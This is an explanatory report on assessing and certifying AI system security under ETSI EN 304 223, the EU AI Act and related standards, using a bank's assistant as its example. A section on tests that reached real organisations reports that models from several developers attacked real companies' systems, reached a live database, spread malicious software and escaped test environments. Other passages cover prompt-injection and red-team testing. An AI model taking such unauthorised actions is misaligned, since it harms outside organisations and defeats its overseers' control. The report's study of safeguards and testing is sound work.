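This checks whether a laboratory can run a test and count the results. The organiser could check a laboratory's skill at finding attacks by planting ten weaknesses in the assistant and counting how many it discovers. Each round would need new weaknesses, because people will tell others about the old ones. The organiser could also have an ordinary client submit the assistant, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested will probably assign its best people.

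Repeat assessments do the same for judgements about documents and processes. Suppose two assessors separately judge the bank on all 49 requirements, each passes it on 44, and they agree on 43, or 88%. Two people who each picked 44 passes at random would agree on about 40. The assessors therefore beat chance by about 3 requirements out of a possible 9, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A scheme owner who saw this result should look at the six disputed requirements and publish a ruling on how to read them.

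ISO/IEC standards include a milder check, in which a competent auditor watches another at work. For evaluations of general-purpose models, the Commission has tried peer review. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed the kind of work its members do at a workshop, to inform EU rules on how to evaluate models. Peer review can catch a bad method, but it doesn't show that a second laboratory would get the same result. It is unclear whether any laboratory can yet join a regular proficiency test for attacks on AI systems. Even in a good scheme, it would be hard to set a reliable reference value from the results of so few laboratories, which is another reason to plant known weaknesses.

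### Tests that reached real organisations

A competent assessor keeps its tests from harming outsiders. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations during security tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. Those tests measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks rather than whether they conformed to a standard, but a laboratory testing the bank's assistant also needs a closed environment, especially if the assistant can send emails or move money.

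Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which a model had to attack a fictional company inside a simulated network. The engineers had invented a name for the company without realising that a real website already used it. The environment also had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have. In a small number of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and in some cases reached a live database.

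The client companies gave a similar account of the cause. OpenAI said that testers had told its models they had no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had given them access. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Anthropic attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one of these cases, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

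Anthropic, a client, found the problem before the laboratory did. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Google's incidents date from May, so the fault had gone undetected for at least two months.

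The public learned of the incidents in stages. Anthropic announced its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta had confirmed theirs by 7 August, when Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular then described all four companies' cases as one issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Irregular later explained that it had waited for its clients to speak first.

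Constantin reads this mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, rather than as four companies losing control of four models. That is a fair account of the cause. The models' behaviour still mattered, because Anthropic described one as going to "extensive lengths", while Irregular played down the sophistication of what happened.

Two other cases from the same summer had different causes. According to Martin, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. At the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given a model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A working network block would have prevented Irregular's incidents, but the institute's test required a connection, so its testers would have needed limits on what the model could do with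 it.

### What test laboratories should have to do

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have suitable facilities, mainly so that conditions there don't spoil the results. Testing a kettle rarely endangers anyone outside the building, but testing an AI system with tools could, so a scheme owner should add requirements that protect outsiders.

The first is to block the internet connection at the network level and check the block from inside the environment before every run, because telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't remove the access. The laboratory and its client should also agree in writing on what the system under test can reach, since a misunderstanding between them contributed here.

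Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain at any time. A more reliable method is to use endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But a model may recognise such a name, suspect a test and behave differently. A laboratory that needs realistic names could register them itself.

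Laboratories can't rely much on monitoring alone. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found three in more than 141,000 runs (Fortune, 2026). If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. Automatic alarms can't easily pick out the incidents either, because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. An alarm for any traffic to an outside address is simpler and would have been enough in Irregular's case. If a test needs the internet, the laboratory should set a maximum time for stopping a run. In a case that OpenAI described, the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

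Clients are partly responsible for time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A laboratory should be able to refuse a deadline that leaves no time to check the environment, and the assessment record should include how much time the laboratory had.

Finally, contracts need an exception to confidentiality. A laboratory that discovers a fault should have to tell the organisations affected by the fault, and every client that used the same environment, within a fixed time and without waiting for a client's press office to approve. The laboratory should also carry insurance for harm to third parties. The insurance that ISO/IEC require of AI management-system certifiers covers failures in certification, and might not compensate a company whose database a model had entered during a test.

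## What a positive result does in law and procurement

How the bank can use a positive result depends on why it needed one. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of certain AI systems must complete an assessment before releasing them. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. Outside the Act, the value of a certificate depends on buyers, insurers and contracts.

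### Which systems need an assessment

The AI Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems. Many have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because of the product they belong to. For instance, an AI system that is a safety component of a medical device is high-risk if EU law requires a third party to assess the device.

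Annex III has an exception for systems that only do a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a decision without materially influencing it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that a provider relying on this exception must still document its reasoning before release.

The bank's assistant answers questions about accounts, so it probably isn't high-risk. A model that scores loan applicants would normally be high-risk, because Annex III covers checks on people's creditworthiness. The bank could apply EN 304 223 to both, but only the scoring model would have to meet the Act's security requirement for high-risk systems.

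That requirement is in Article 15. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Article 15 sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so assessors face the same difficulty as with "withstand" in EN 304 223.

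### Internal control or a notified body

Annex III has eight groups of uses. For seven of them, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. Many high-risk systems therefore never need a third-party assessment.

The remaining group is biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a law firm's copy of the same article, lets providers of these systems choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated for this work. Without such standards, providers have to use a notified body.

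| System | Procedure | Role of a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Required |
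| AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with extra checks for AI | Depends on the product and sometimes on the standards applied |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | The rules for that sector | Outside the Act's procedures |

Instead of harmonised standards, a provider can apply common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing.

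Under internal control, the bank would check its own quality management and technical documentation for the scoring model, sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. It could still hire an outside laboratory to attack the model, but the laboratory's report wouldn't replace any of these steps. No one outside the bank has to review the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

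Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and later checks that the provider still follows its procedures. It can inspect the training and test data. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body has to run its own, and as a last resort it can get access to the trained model. The bank's assessor would have to negotiate for most of these powers.

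Providers can normally choose any notified body, which lets them look for a lenient one. But for systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body. The Omnibus adds another exception for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems that form part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays. This will affect few systems, because biometrics is the only group in Annex III that can require a notified body.

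The Omnibus also introduced codes that specify which kinds of AI systems each notified body may assess. Emotion recognition has one code, generative AI has another, and AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies. Providers can use these codes to check whether a notified body's designation covers their kind of system.

### Criticism of the procedures

Jacobs and colleagues compared these procedures with those in EU product laws and found several gaps. Under internal control, the provider assesses its quality management only once, and no outsider later checks whether it follows its own rules. For products, the assessment might not cover quality management. Some product laws let a manufacturer have one specimen examined and then check for itself that later units match it. This can work for a mechanical part, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive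 for an AI system that keeps learning, or whose behaviour is hard to predict, unless the assessor also looks at how the organisation deals with change.

They also object to how the Act decides which products contain high-risk AI. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment. Legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind, so adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its class.

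Their clearest example is custom-made medical software. If it informs decisions that could cause a patient's death, it can belong to the highest-risk class of device. But custom-made devices don't need a third-party assessment unless they are implantable devices in that class. An AI safety component in such software is therefore exempt from assessment by a notified body and from all the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Jacobs and colleagues consider this an oversight that needs urgent correction.

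The Omnibus, which took effect ten days after Jacobs and colleagues published their article, resolves part of the dispute. The Commission had proposed adding a quality management assessment for products while dropping the extra checks on technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the problem, since some manufacturers could then pass without anyone assessing the AI system itself. The final law requires both the quality management assessment and the documentation checks, along with continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

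On a strict reading of a disputed rule, the AI in a product isn't high-risk if the manufacturer can avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it is, and the Omnibus now supports them. It makes clear that a product can contain high-risk AI and still qualify for self-assessment, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It doesn't specify who then assesses the quality management system.

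The gap for custom-made devices remains, and most Annex III systems still fall under internal control. The best argument for internal control is the shortage of competent assessors. If notified bodies had to assess every employer's CV filter, providers would face long queues or hurried reviews. That is a good reason to phase in outside assessments, but a weaker reason to leave credit scoring to self-assessment permanently. Jacobs and colleagues work for a body that accredits assessors and would gain work from stricter rules, but the gaps they found are still real.

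### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Because Article 15 is so general, a provider will want to know in advance what will satisfy the authorities. EU law deals with this through harmonised standards:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law.
2. A committee drafts it, with an annex showing which legal requirements it is meant to cover.
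3. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote, and the European bodies publish the result.
4. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It can exclude parts that it considers inadequate.
5. A provider applies the cited standard. Authorities must then presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Suppose an authority investigates two banks' loan-scoring models in 2028. One bank applied a cited cybersecurity standard, so the authority has to presume that its model complies with Article 15 unless there is evidence against it, such as a successful attack. The other bank applied EN 304 223 instead, so it has to explain how its measures meet each part of Article 15, even if its model is more secure.

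EN 304 223's status as a European Standard does not by itself create this presumption. A European Standard is harmonised only if the Commission requested it, and it creates the presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and it does not appear to have cited EN 304 223.

The bank could still use its threat analysis, asset inventory and attack tests in the technical documentation for the scoring model. It would have to explain how they satisfy Article 15, and it would also have to fill any gaps.

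For biometric systems, a cited standard can also affect whether an outsider examines the system. A provider can choose internal control only if standards or common specifications cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. If the cybersecurity standard is late, the provider may have to use a notified body even when every other standard is ready.

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but only for the requirements the certificate covers and only if the Official Journal has cited the scheme. The first such scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria and wasn't written for AI, so a certificate under it is unlikely to show whether a model resists poisoning.

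### The draft cybersecurity standard for the Act

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15. It covers high-risk systems over their whole life, but providers of other systems can also use it. It requires providers to identify their system's circumstances, weaknesses, threats and risks, and then choose measures. Its structure closely follows Article 15, with sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five types of attack.

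The draft has about eleven pages on measures against the five types of attack, and at most about a page on threats to generative models. Some of the general measures will also help against prompt injection, but a provider that builds on a language model may find little that is specific to language models.

The draft differs most from EN 304 223 on testing. It has separate requirements for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and exploitation of the model, and for red-team tests that combine attacks. It also covers what testers should assume the attacker knows. EN 304 223 leaves all this to the developer, the operator or their assessor.

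According to its scope, the draft gives "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". These would be an improvement if they let two assessors reach the same verdict from the same evidence. However, the section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with the sections on exploitation testing and red-teaming and the start of the documentation section, so it can hardly contain detailed limits for every kind of attack and system. Providers will probably have to set and justify at least some limits themselves.

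The draft also lets a provider use an alternative when a technique isn't reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible in a field where defences become outdated quickly, but it makes the criteria less objective. If the final standard accepts any plausible reason, two banks with very different limits on attack success could get the same presumption of conformity.

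CEN-CENELEC opened a public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18282, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the catalogue's target date of 27 August 2025. The enquiry ran until July. According to its cover, the draft is not a European Standard and should not be referred to as one. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The committee still has to deal with the comments, so the text that a supplier claims to comply with today may change. The Commission would also have to cite the finished standard before it could create a presumption of conformity.

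### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The main reasons for the delay were late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

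These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the cybersecurity standard on time, providers will have almost eleven months to apply it before December 2027, minus the time the Commission takes to cite it. If publication is delayed by another eight months, they will have less than twelve weeks.

The rules apply to systems already on the market only if the provider significantly changes their design after the relevant date. Once one unit is on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, provided the design stays the same. A bank that releases its scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without an assessment under the Act, which gives providers a reason to release systems early. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

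### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of the AI Act's new dates. A company that sells loan-scoring software to banks may have to comply with both laws.

To reduce duplication, the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers use the same evidence to show compliance with both it and the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the system also counts as meeting Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity covers Article 15. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

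The manufacturer also has to show in the declaration that it has dealt with attacks on the model, because secure updates and sound password handling don't protect a scoring model from poisoned training data. The rule covers only Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so the manufacturer still has to meet the rest of the AI Act. A bank that builds a model only for its own use probably can't use the rule, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies put on the market.

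The Cyber Resilience Act can also require a stricter procedure for certain security-sensitive products, such as software that manages people's identities and access. If one of these products is also a high-risk AI system assessed through internal control under the AI Act, the manufacturer has to follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for the security requirements. That can mean a third-party assessment, which the AI Act alone wouldn't require.

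### Voluntary certificates

The bank's assistant doesn't need a notified body, but the bank may still want something to show its customers. On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution launched three AI assessment schemes. It shares the initials BSI with the German security office mentioned earlier, but they are separate organisations. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them:

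| Scheme | Basis | What BSI assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Annex VII of the AI Act | Technical documentation, quality management and, where applicable, model capabilities and datasets | Preparation for a formal assessment, until BSI becomes a notified body |
| Performance of language-model applications | The application's intended performance | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | Report on results, strengths and weaknesses |
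| AI risk management | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | How well the developer identifies, controls and manages a product's risks | Certificate, technical report and a BSI mark |

The biometric service is a pilot. BSI plans to issue certificates under the Act, but they can't have legal effect until a member state designates it as a notified body. The Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for the same kinds of biometric system in March, but DEKRA hasn't announced a designation either. Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent but doesn't give its certificates legal force. If few companies have obtained designations by December 2027, providers of biometric systems may struggle to find a notified body in time.

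The performance scheme is the closest match for the bank's assistant, because BSI tests the finished application together with its prompts, retrieved documents and filters. But none of the listed measures covers resistance to attack. An assistant could answer every ordinary question correctly and still follow instructions hidden in a customer's document.

Both documents behind the risk-management certificate give guidance rather than requirements that a product can pass or fail, so the verdict depends heavily on BSI's own criteria. A buyer should ask to see those criteria and the technical report.

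Biometric Update gives no validity period for any of the three. For comparison, under the AI Act a notified body's certificate for a biometric system is valid for at most four years. That seems long for a system whose parts may change every few months.

Other schemes deal with AI security more directly. HITRUST, an American certification organisation, launched an AI security certification in late 2024 with up to 44 requirements. A company adds it to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. An approved outside firm checks the company's controls, and HITRUST reviews that firm's work before issuing the certificate. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which general assessment the company uses.

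The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme uses a catalogue of 243 controls. At the basic level, a company fills in a questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers. A higher level requires certification of the company's AI management system, and these certificates normally last three years. The programme mainly checks whether a company has suitable controls, and a buyer cannot learn from the certificate how often attacks on a particular assistant succeed.

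### What buyers and insurers do with the results

There is little evidence that voluntary AI certificates affect purchases. Biometric Update reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want independent evidence about AI products, but it names no tender that required a certificate and no insurer that lowered a premium for one. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Respondents did not have to act on that answer, and BSI sells such validation. Stronger evidence would be buyers rejecting uncertified products or paying more for certified ones.

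A buyer can still give a certificate a definite effect through a contract. If the bank buys its assistant from a vendor, the contract could require a current certificate for the version the bank will use, and could allow the bank to read the full report and to end the contract if the certificate lapses. The vendor's claim to meet EN 304 223 would then be a promise the bank could enforce. The promise would be easier to enforce if the contract also set the attack success rate the bank will tolerate.

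Public buyers have less freedom, because EU procurement rules normally require them to accept equivalent solutions when they cite a standard in a tender. A vendor that followed a different AI security standard could therefore try to show that it offers the same protection. If the tender cited EN 304 223, that claim would be hard to judge, because the standard sets no level of resistance to compare against.

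For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives buyers help that EN 304 223 doesn't. If the bank builds its scoring model on another firm's model, the two firms must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the bank needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly names suppliers of AI models and allows fines for breaking this rule. The duty also applies to open-source suppliers if they provide a general-purpose model.

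The position is different if the bank turns a finished AI system that isn't high-risk into one that is. The original provider then has to share documentation, explain known limitations and give the bank access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not make this change. The bank should therefore read the provider's terms before it starts building.

An insurer could use a certificate to decide whether to offer cover, how much to charge or which losses to exclude. To justify a discount, it would need to know whether certified systems cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified systems. Until it has such data, the insurer may find a certificate more useful for answering its questions about access controls, testing and incident plans.

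A positive result doesn't protect the bank or its supplier from every claim for damages. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking lets a product onto the market but doesn't protect its maker from product liability. They advise providers to look for risks that the required procedure doesn't cover. For the scoring model, that could mean paying for an attack test even though the law allows the bank to assess itself.

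## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

A certificate for the bank's assistant covers one configuration, and the bank will probably change that configuration within days. Even if the bank changes nothing, attackers will find new methods. The bank and its certifier therefore need to know how long each finding holds and what should prompt a recheck.

### Which changes undo which findings

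| Change | Findings it can invalidate | Findings that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Attack tests, file hashes, the supplier's test report | Tool permissions, staff training |
| System prompt | Tests for prompt injection and leaks | File hashes, checks on the supplier |
| Documents the assistant can search | Tests for hidden instructions, review of sources | Direct tests of the lookup tool |
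| Tools and permissions | Threat analysis, finding that permissions are no wider than necessary | Records of training data |
| Guardrails, such as the answer filter | Attack success rate of the whole assistant | Tests of the model without the filter |
| Usage | Threat analysis, query limits | File hashes, access settings |
| Known attacks | The claim that the assistant withstands attacks | Records and procedures |

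The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A one-line edit to the system prompt can invalidate the results of an attack test, while a move to faster servers may affect only the findings about hosting. A change can also make an earlier result more serious without making it wrong. If the bank later lets the lookup tool open the accounts of a customer's relatives, some of the attacks the tool blocked in the earlier test could succeed.

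ETSI EN 304 223 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2), but the provision isn't binding and the standard doesn't define "major". When the model changes, organisations must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3), which on a natural reading includes a new version of a model they already use. Operators must also tell users before updating a model (5.2.3-4). If the bank only rewrites its system prompt, its clearest duty is to reconsider the threats (5.1.3-1.1), which may not involve any new attack tests.

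### Audits at intervals

Certifiers traditionally deal with change by repeating their audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for auditors of management systems, a certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year and does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance visit covers only part of the management system, but it includes earlier failures, complaints and significant changes. The client must also report important changes between visits.

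Annual visits work reasonably well for a training programme or an incident plan, which change slowly. They work less well for the assistant in the earlier example, which the bank changed 240 times last year. Most of those versions would go unexamined, and the certifier would depend on the bank to recognise which changes were important enough to report.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests combining calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge and reassessment after particular events. For the bank, these could be an annual audit, daily checks of access settings, a red-team exercise every six months and new attack tests whenever the model changes. The intervals are a matter of judgement, and *R-BED* presents its own defaults as illustrative rather than derived from data.

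### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose the bank retrains its loan-scoring model every month. If the original assessment covered the retraining method, the permitted data and the limits on performance, routine retraining within those limits shouldn't require a new assessment. The Act explicitly makes a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release. If the bank starts using the model to screen tenants, the purpose has changed and the bank needs a new assessment. Replacing the model with one of a different type is harder to classify, because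 the answer depends on what the bank planned and on how much the change must affect compliance to require a new assessment.

In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Until they appear, a provider that assesses itself also decides whether a change is substantial. But a provider with a certificate from a notified body must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

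A customer can also become responsible for the assessment. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. A bank that buys a scoring system and retrains it on its own customers should therefore ask the vendor which changes the original assessment allowed for.

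### Continuous auditing in TS 104 008

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), is a more ambitious answer to frequent system changes. ETSI promotes the method as support for the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release. The Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require it.

#### From requirements to thresholds

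The organisation first collects the requirements that apply to one system into a "conformity specification". If requirements conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policies. Each source must contain something the organisation can audit continuously and turn into metrics. EN 304 223 would qualify, although its provisions on training and planning would yield few useful metrics.

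The next stage, "operationalization", turns these requirements into measurements. The organisation chooses quality dimensions, which must include cybersecurity, robustness, accuracy and avoidance of unwanted bias. It lists the risks under each dimension, writes requirements that address them, and gives each requirement at least one metric. It must specify how often to check each requirement and justify any threshold by the system's use, setting and risk class. It must also identify sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system and in any AI tool used for testing.

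ETSI illustrates this with an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets:

| Step | ETSI's example |
|---|---|
| Sources | AI Act, Article 15, and GDPR, Article 25 |
| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Risk | Names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in summaries or logs |
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs |
| Metric and threshold | At most 0.5% of outputs and log entries contain detected personal data |
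| Measurement | Automatic search for names and patterns, weekly and at each deployment |
| Result | 0.3%, so the system passes |

The threshold allows some personal data even though the requirement allows none. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is a fair reason to tolerate some alarms, but it hardly justifies leaving them unexamined. If the tool scanned 10,000 outputs, 0.3% would be 30 alarms, few enough for someone to read them all and count the real leaks.

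The organisation records all these choices in a machine-readable file that sets up the assessment software. Stakeholders review and approve the method at the start, and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. The file can also configure the software to query a supplier's conformity status. If the bank's model supplier offered such a connection, the bank could learn that the supplier had failed a check.

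#### Triggers, evidence and status

An assessment cycle can start on a schedule, after a system update, or in response to a problem such as worse performance, a security anomaly or data drift (a change in the data the system receives). ETSI requires a stated frequency for every requirement, and the process runs each time the organisation deploys a new model.

ETSI's second example measures drift with the population stability index:

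PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the original data in category i, and qᵢ is the share of recent data in that category. Suppose 50% of the bank's questions used to concern balances, 30% cards and 20% loans, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is about 0.24, which is above the 0.20 limit in ETSI's example. That change would be a good reason to revisit the threat analysis, but it doesn't show that the assistant has become less secure. Conversely, one malicious document among thousands could do serious harm while barely changing the index.

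Once a cycle starts, software gathers evidence such as logs, model weights, configuration files, change records and incident reports. It reads some metrics from these files and runs tests to measure the others. It then compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report that links each result to a requirement and to the supporting evidence. The organisation has to store the measurements, outcomes and reports so that auditors can trace them later.

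If the results meet the thresholds, the system gets or keeps its conformity status. If they don't, the status has to be "either revoked or adjusted". In the drift example, a sales-forecasting model scores 0.27 and becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The provider then gets eight days to retrain it. ETSI doesn't say whether the system may keep running in the meantime. That may not matter much for a sales forecast, but a scheme for assistants that move money needs a rule on whether they can keep running during retraining.

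#### Who reviews the results

In the self-assessment path, the provider reviews the report and records the status itself. In the third-party path, the provider gives an independent body access to the report and evidence, possibly through a connection that lets the body's software read new results automatically, and the body then makes its own determination.

A provider can also use either kind of report to seek certification. An accredited certifier audits the report and could issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which software can renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for making the automated decision correctly and impartially.

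### What pilots have tested

TS 104 008 itself appears to have no published pilot. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes the nearest evidence, a trial of an earlier version of the method in the EU-SEC project on cloud security. Banking industry partners provided two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. A tool called Clouditor collected evidence from both services and checked it against selected requirements. The certifying body received the results and issued a certificate after a successful evaluation.

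The trial shows that software can send the evidence from a running service to a certifier, even when two services have different designs. But neither service was an AI system, and the trial showed only that the method is technically feasible, not that it catches security failures sooner than an annual audit would. Knoblauch and Großmann both work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped develop the method, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

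*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) reports a small pilot of a related tool in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The pilot tested an Italian startup's assistant for writing data protection assessments. Testers ran their tools separately and imported the results into a shared dashboard and report generator. This worked, but they didn't use the component that runs tests automatically, which continuous auditing depends on.

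### Replacing the bank's model

Suppose the bank's certificate covers version 3 of a hosted model. On 1 March, the supplier announces that it will withdraw version 3 on 30 April and offers version 4 as a replacement. The certificate remains valid for now, because the bank still runs the configuration that passed.

The announcement should start a reassessment. The bank tells its certifier, gets early access to version 4 and connects it to a copy of the assistant with test accounts. It shouldn't wait for the trigger in TS 104 008 if "deployed" means that customers are already using the new model. Before testing, the bank checks what else has changed. Version 4 might accept images, store prompts in another country or call tools in a new way, and each of these would affect findings other than those from the attack tests.

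| Earlier finding | Does it still hold? | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool opens only the logged-in customer's account | Yes, if the code and permissions are the same | Compares hashes and repeats a short direct test |
| The customer must confirm every transfer | Yes, on the same condition | Repeats the test, including a lost connection |
| Hidden instructions rarely cause false statements | No | Runs the full attack test on the model and filter together |
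| The supplier tested its model | No, because the report covers version 3 | Asks for a new report and re-runs its own evaluations |
| The supplier handles customer data properly | Perhaps | Compares the terms and hosting arrangements |
| The threat analysis is complete | Perhaps | Reviews new functions and any new attacks |
| Staff have training and an incident plan | Yes | Adds version 4 to the plan and keeps the other records |

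Suppose the bank's rule is that the 95% upper bound on the success rate for false statements must be below 2%. Version 3 passed with 5 successes in 800 attempts, which gives a bound of about 1.3%. Version 4 has 14 successes in 800. The measured rate is 1.75%, but the bound is about 2.7%, so version 4 fails.

The bank then tightens its filter. This is another change, so the bank tests the assistant with 800 new attacks, rather than the ones it used to improve the filter, and checks that the assistant still answers ordinary questions. This time 6 attacks succeed, the bound is about 1.5%, and the assistant passes. The certifier reviews the results and the findings the bank wants to carry over, then amends the certificate to name version 4, the new filter and the new configuration fingerprint. The old audit of staff training keeps its original date so that the evidence doesn't look newer than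 it is.

If the bank isn't ready by 30 April, it should switch the assistant off or limit it to functions that don't depend on the missing results. It can't present version 4 as certified just because the certificate has two years left.

The supplier might also replace the model without warning. The certificate would then describe an assistant that no longer exists, and the bank might find out only when its test results changed. The certifier should suspend the certificate from the date of the change, if anyone can establish it, and show the suspension in the public register. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1), but the model runs on someone else's servers, so the bank can return to version 3 only if the supplier still offers it.

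### How far to trust automatic checks

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* says that audits typically happen every six to twelve months, and claims that continuous auditing eliminates the gaps between them, but it can do this only for things that software measures. In 2023 slides with the same title, Knoblauch acknowledged that the method still needs manual assessment, that translating requirements into metrics can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality can't be measured.

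Software can't fully check many provisions of EN 304 223. It can confirm that logging is on, that access settings haven't changed and that file hashes match. It can also count how many staff finished a course, but it can't determine whether a threat analysis is sound or fully replace an expert who studies a filter and invents a new attack. Assessors should keep human audits and red-team exercises for these parts. A status that updates every morning can make a two-year-old threat analysis look current, so a certificate should list which provisions software monitors and when a person last checked the others.

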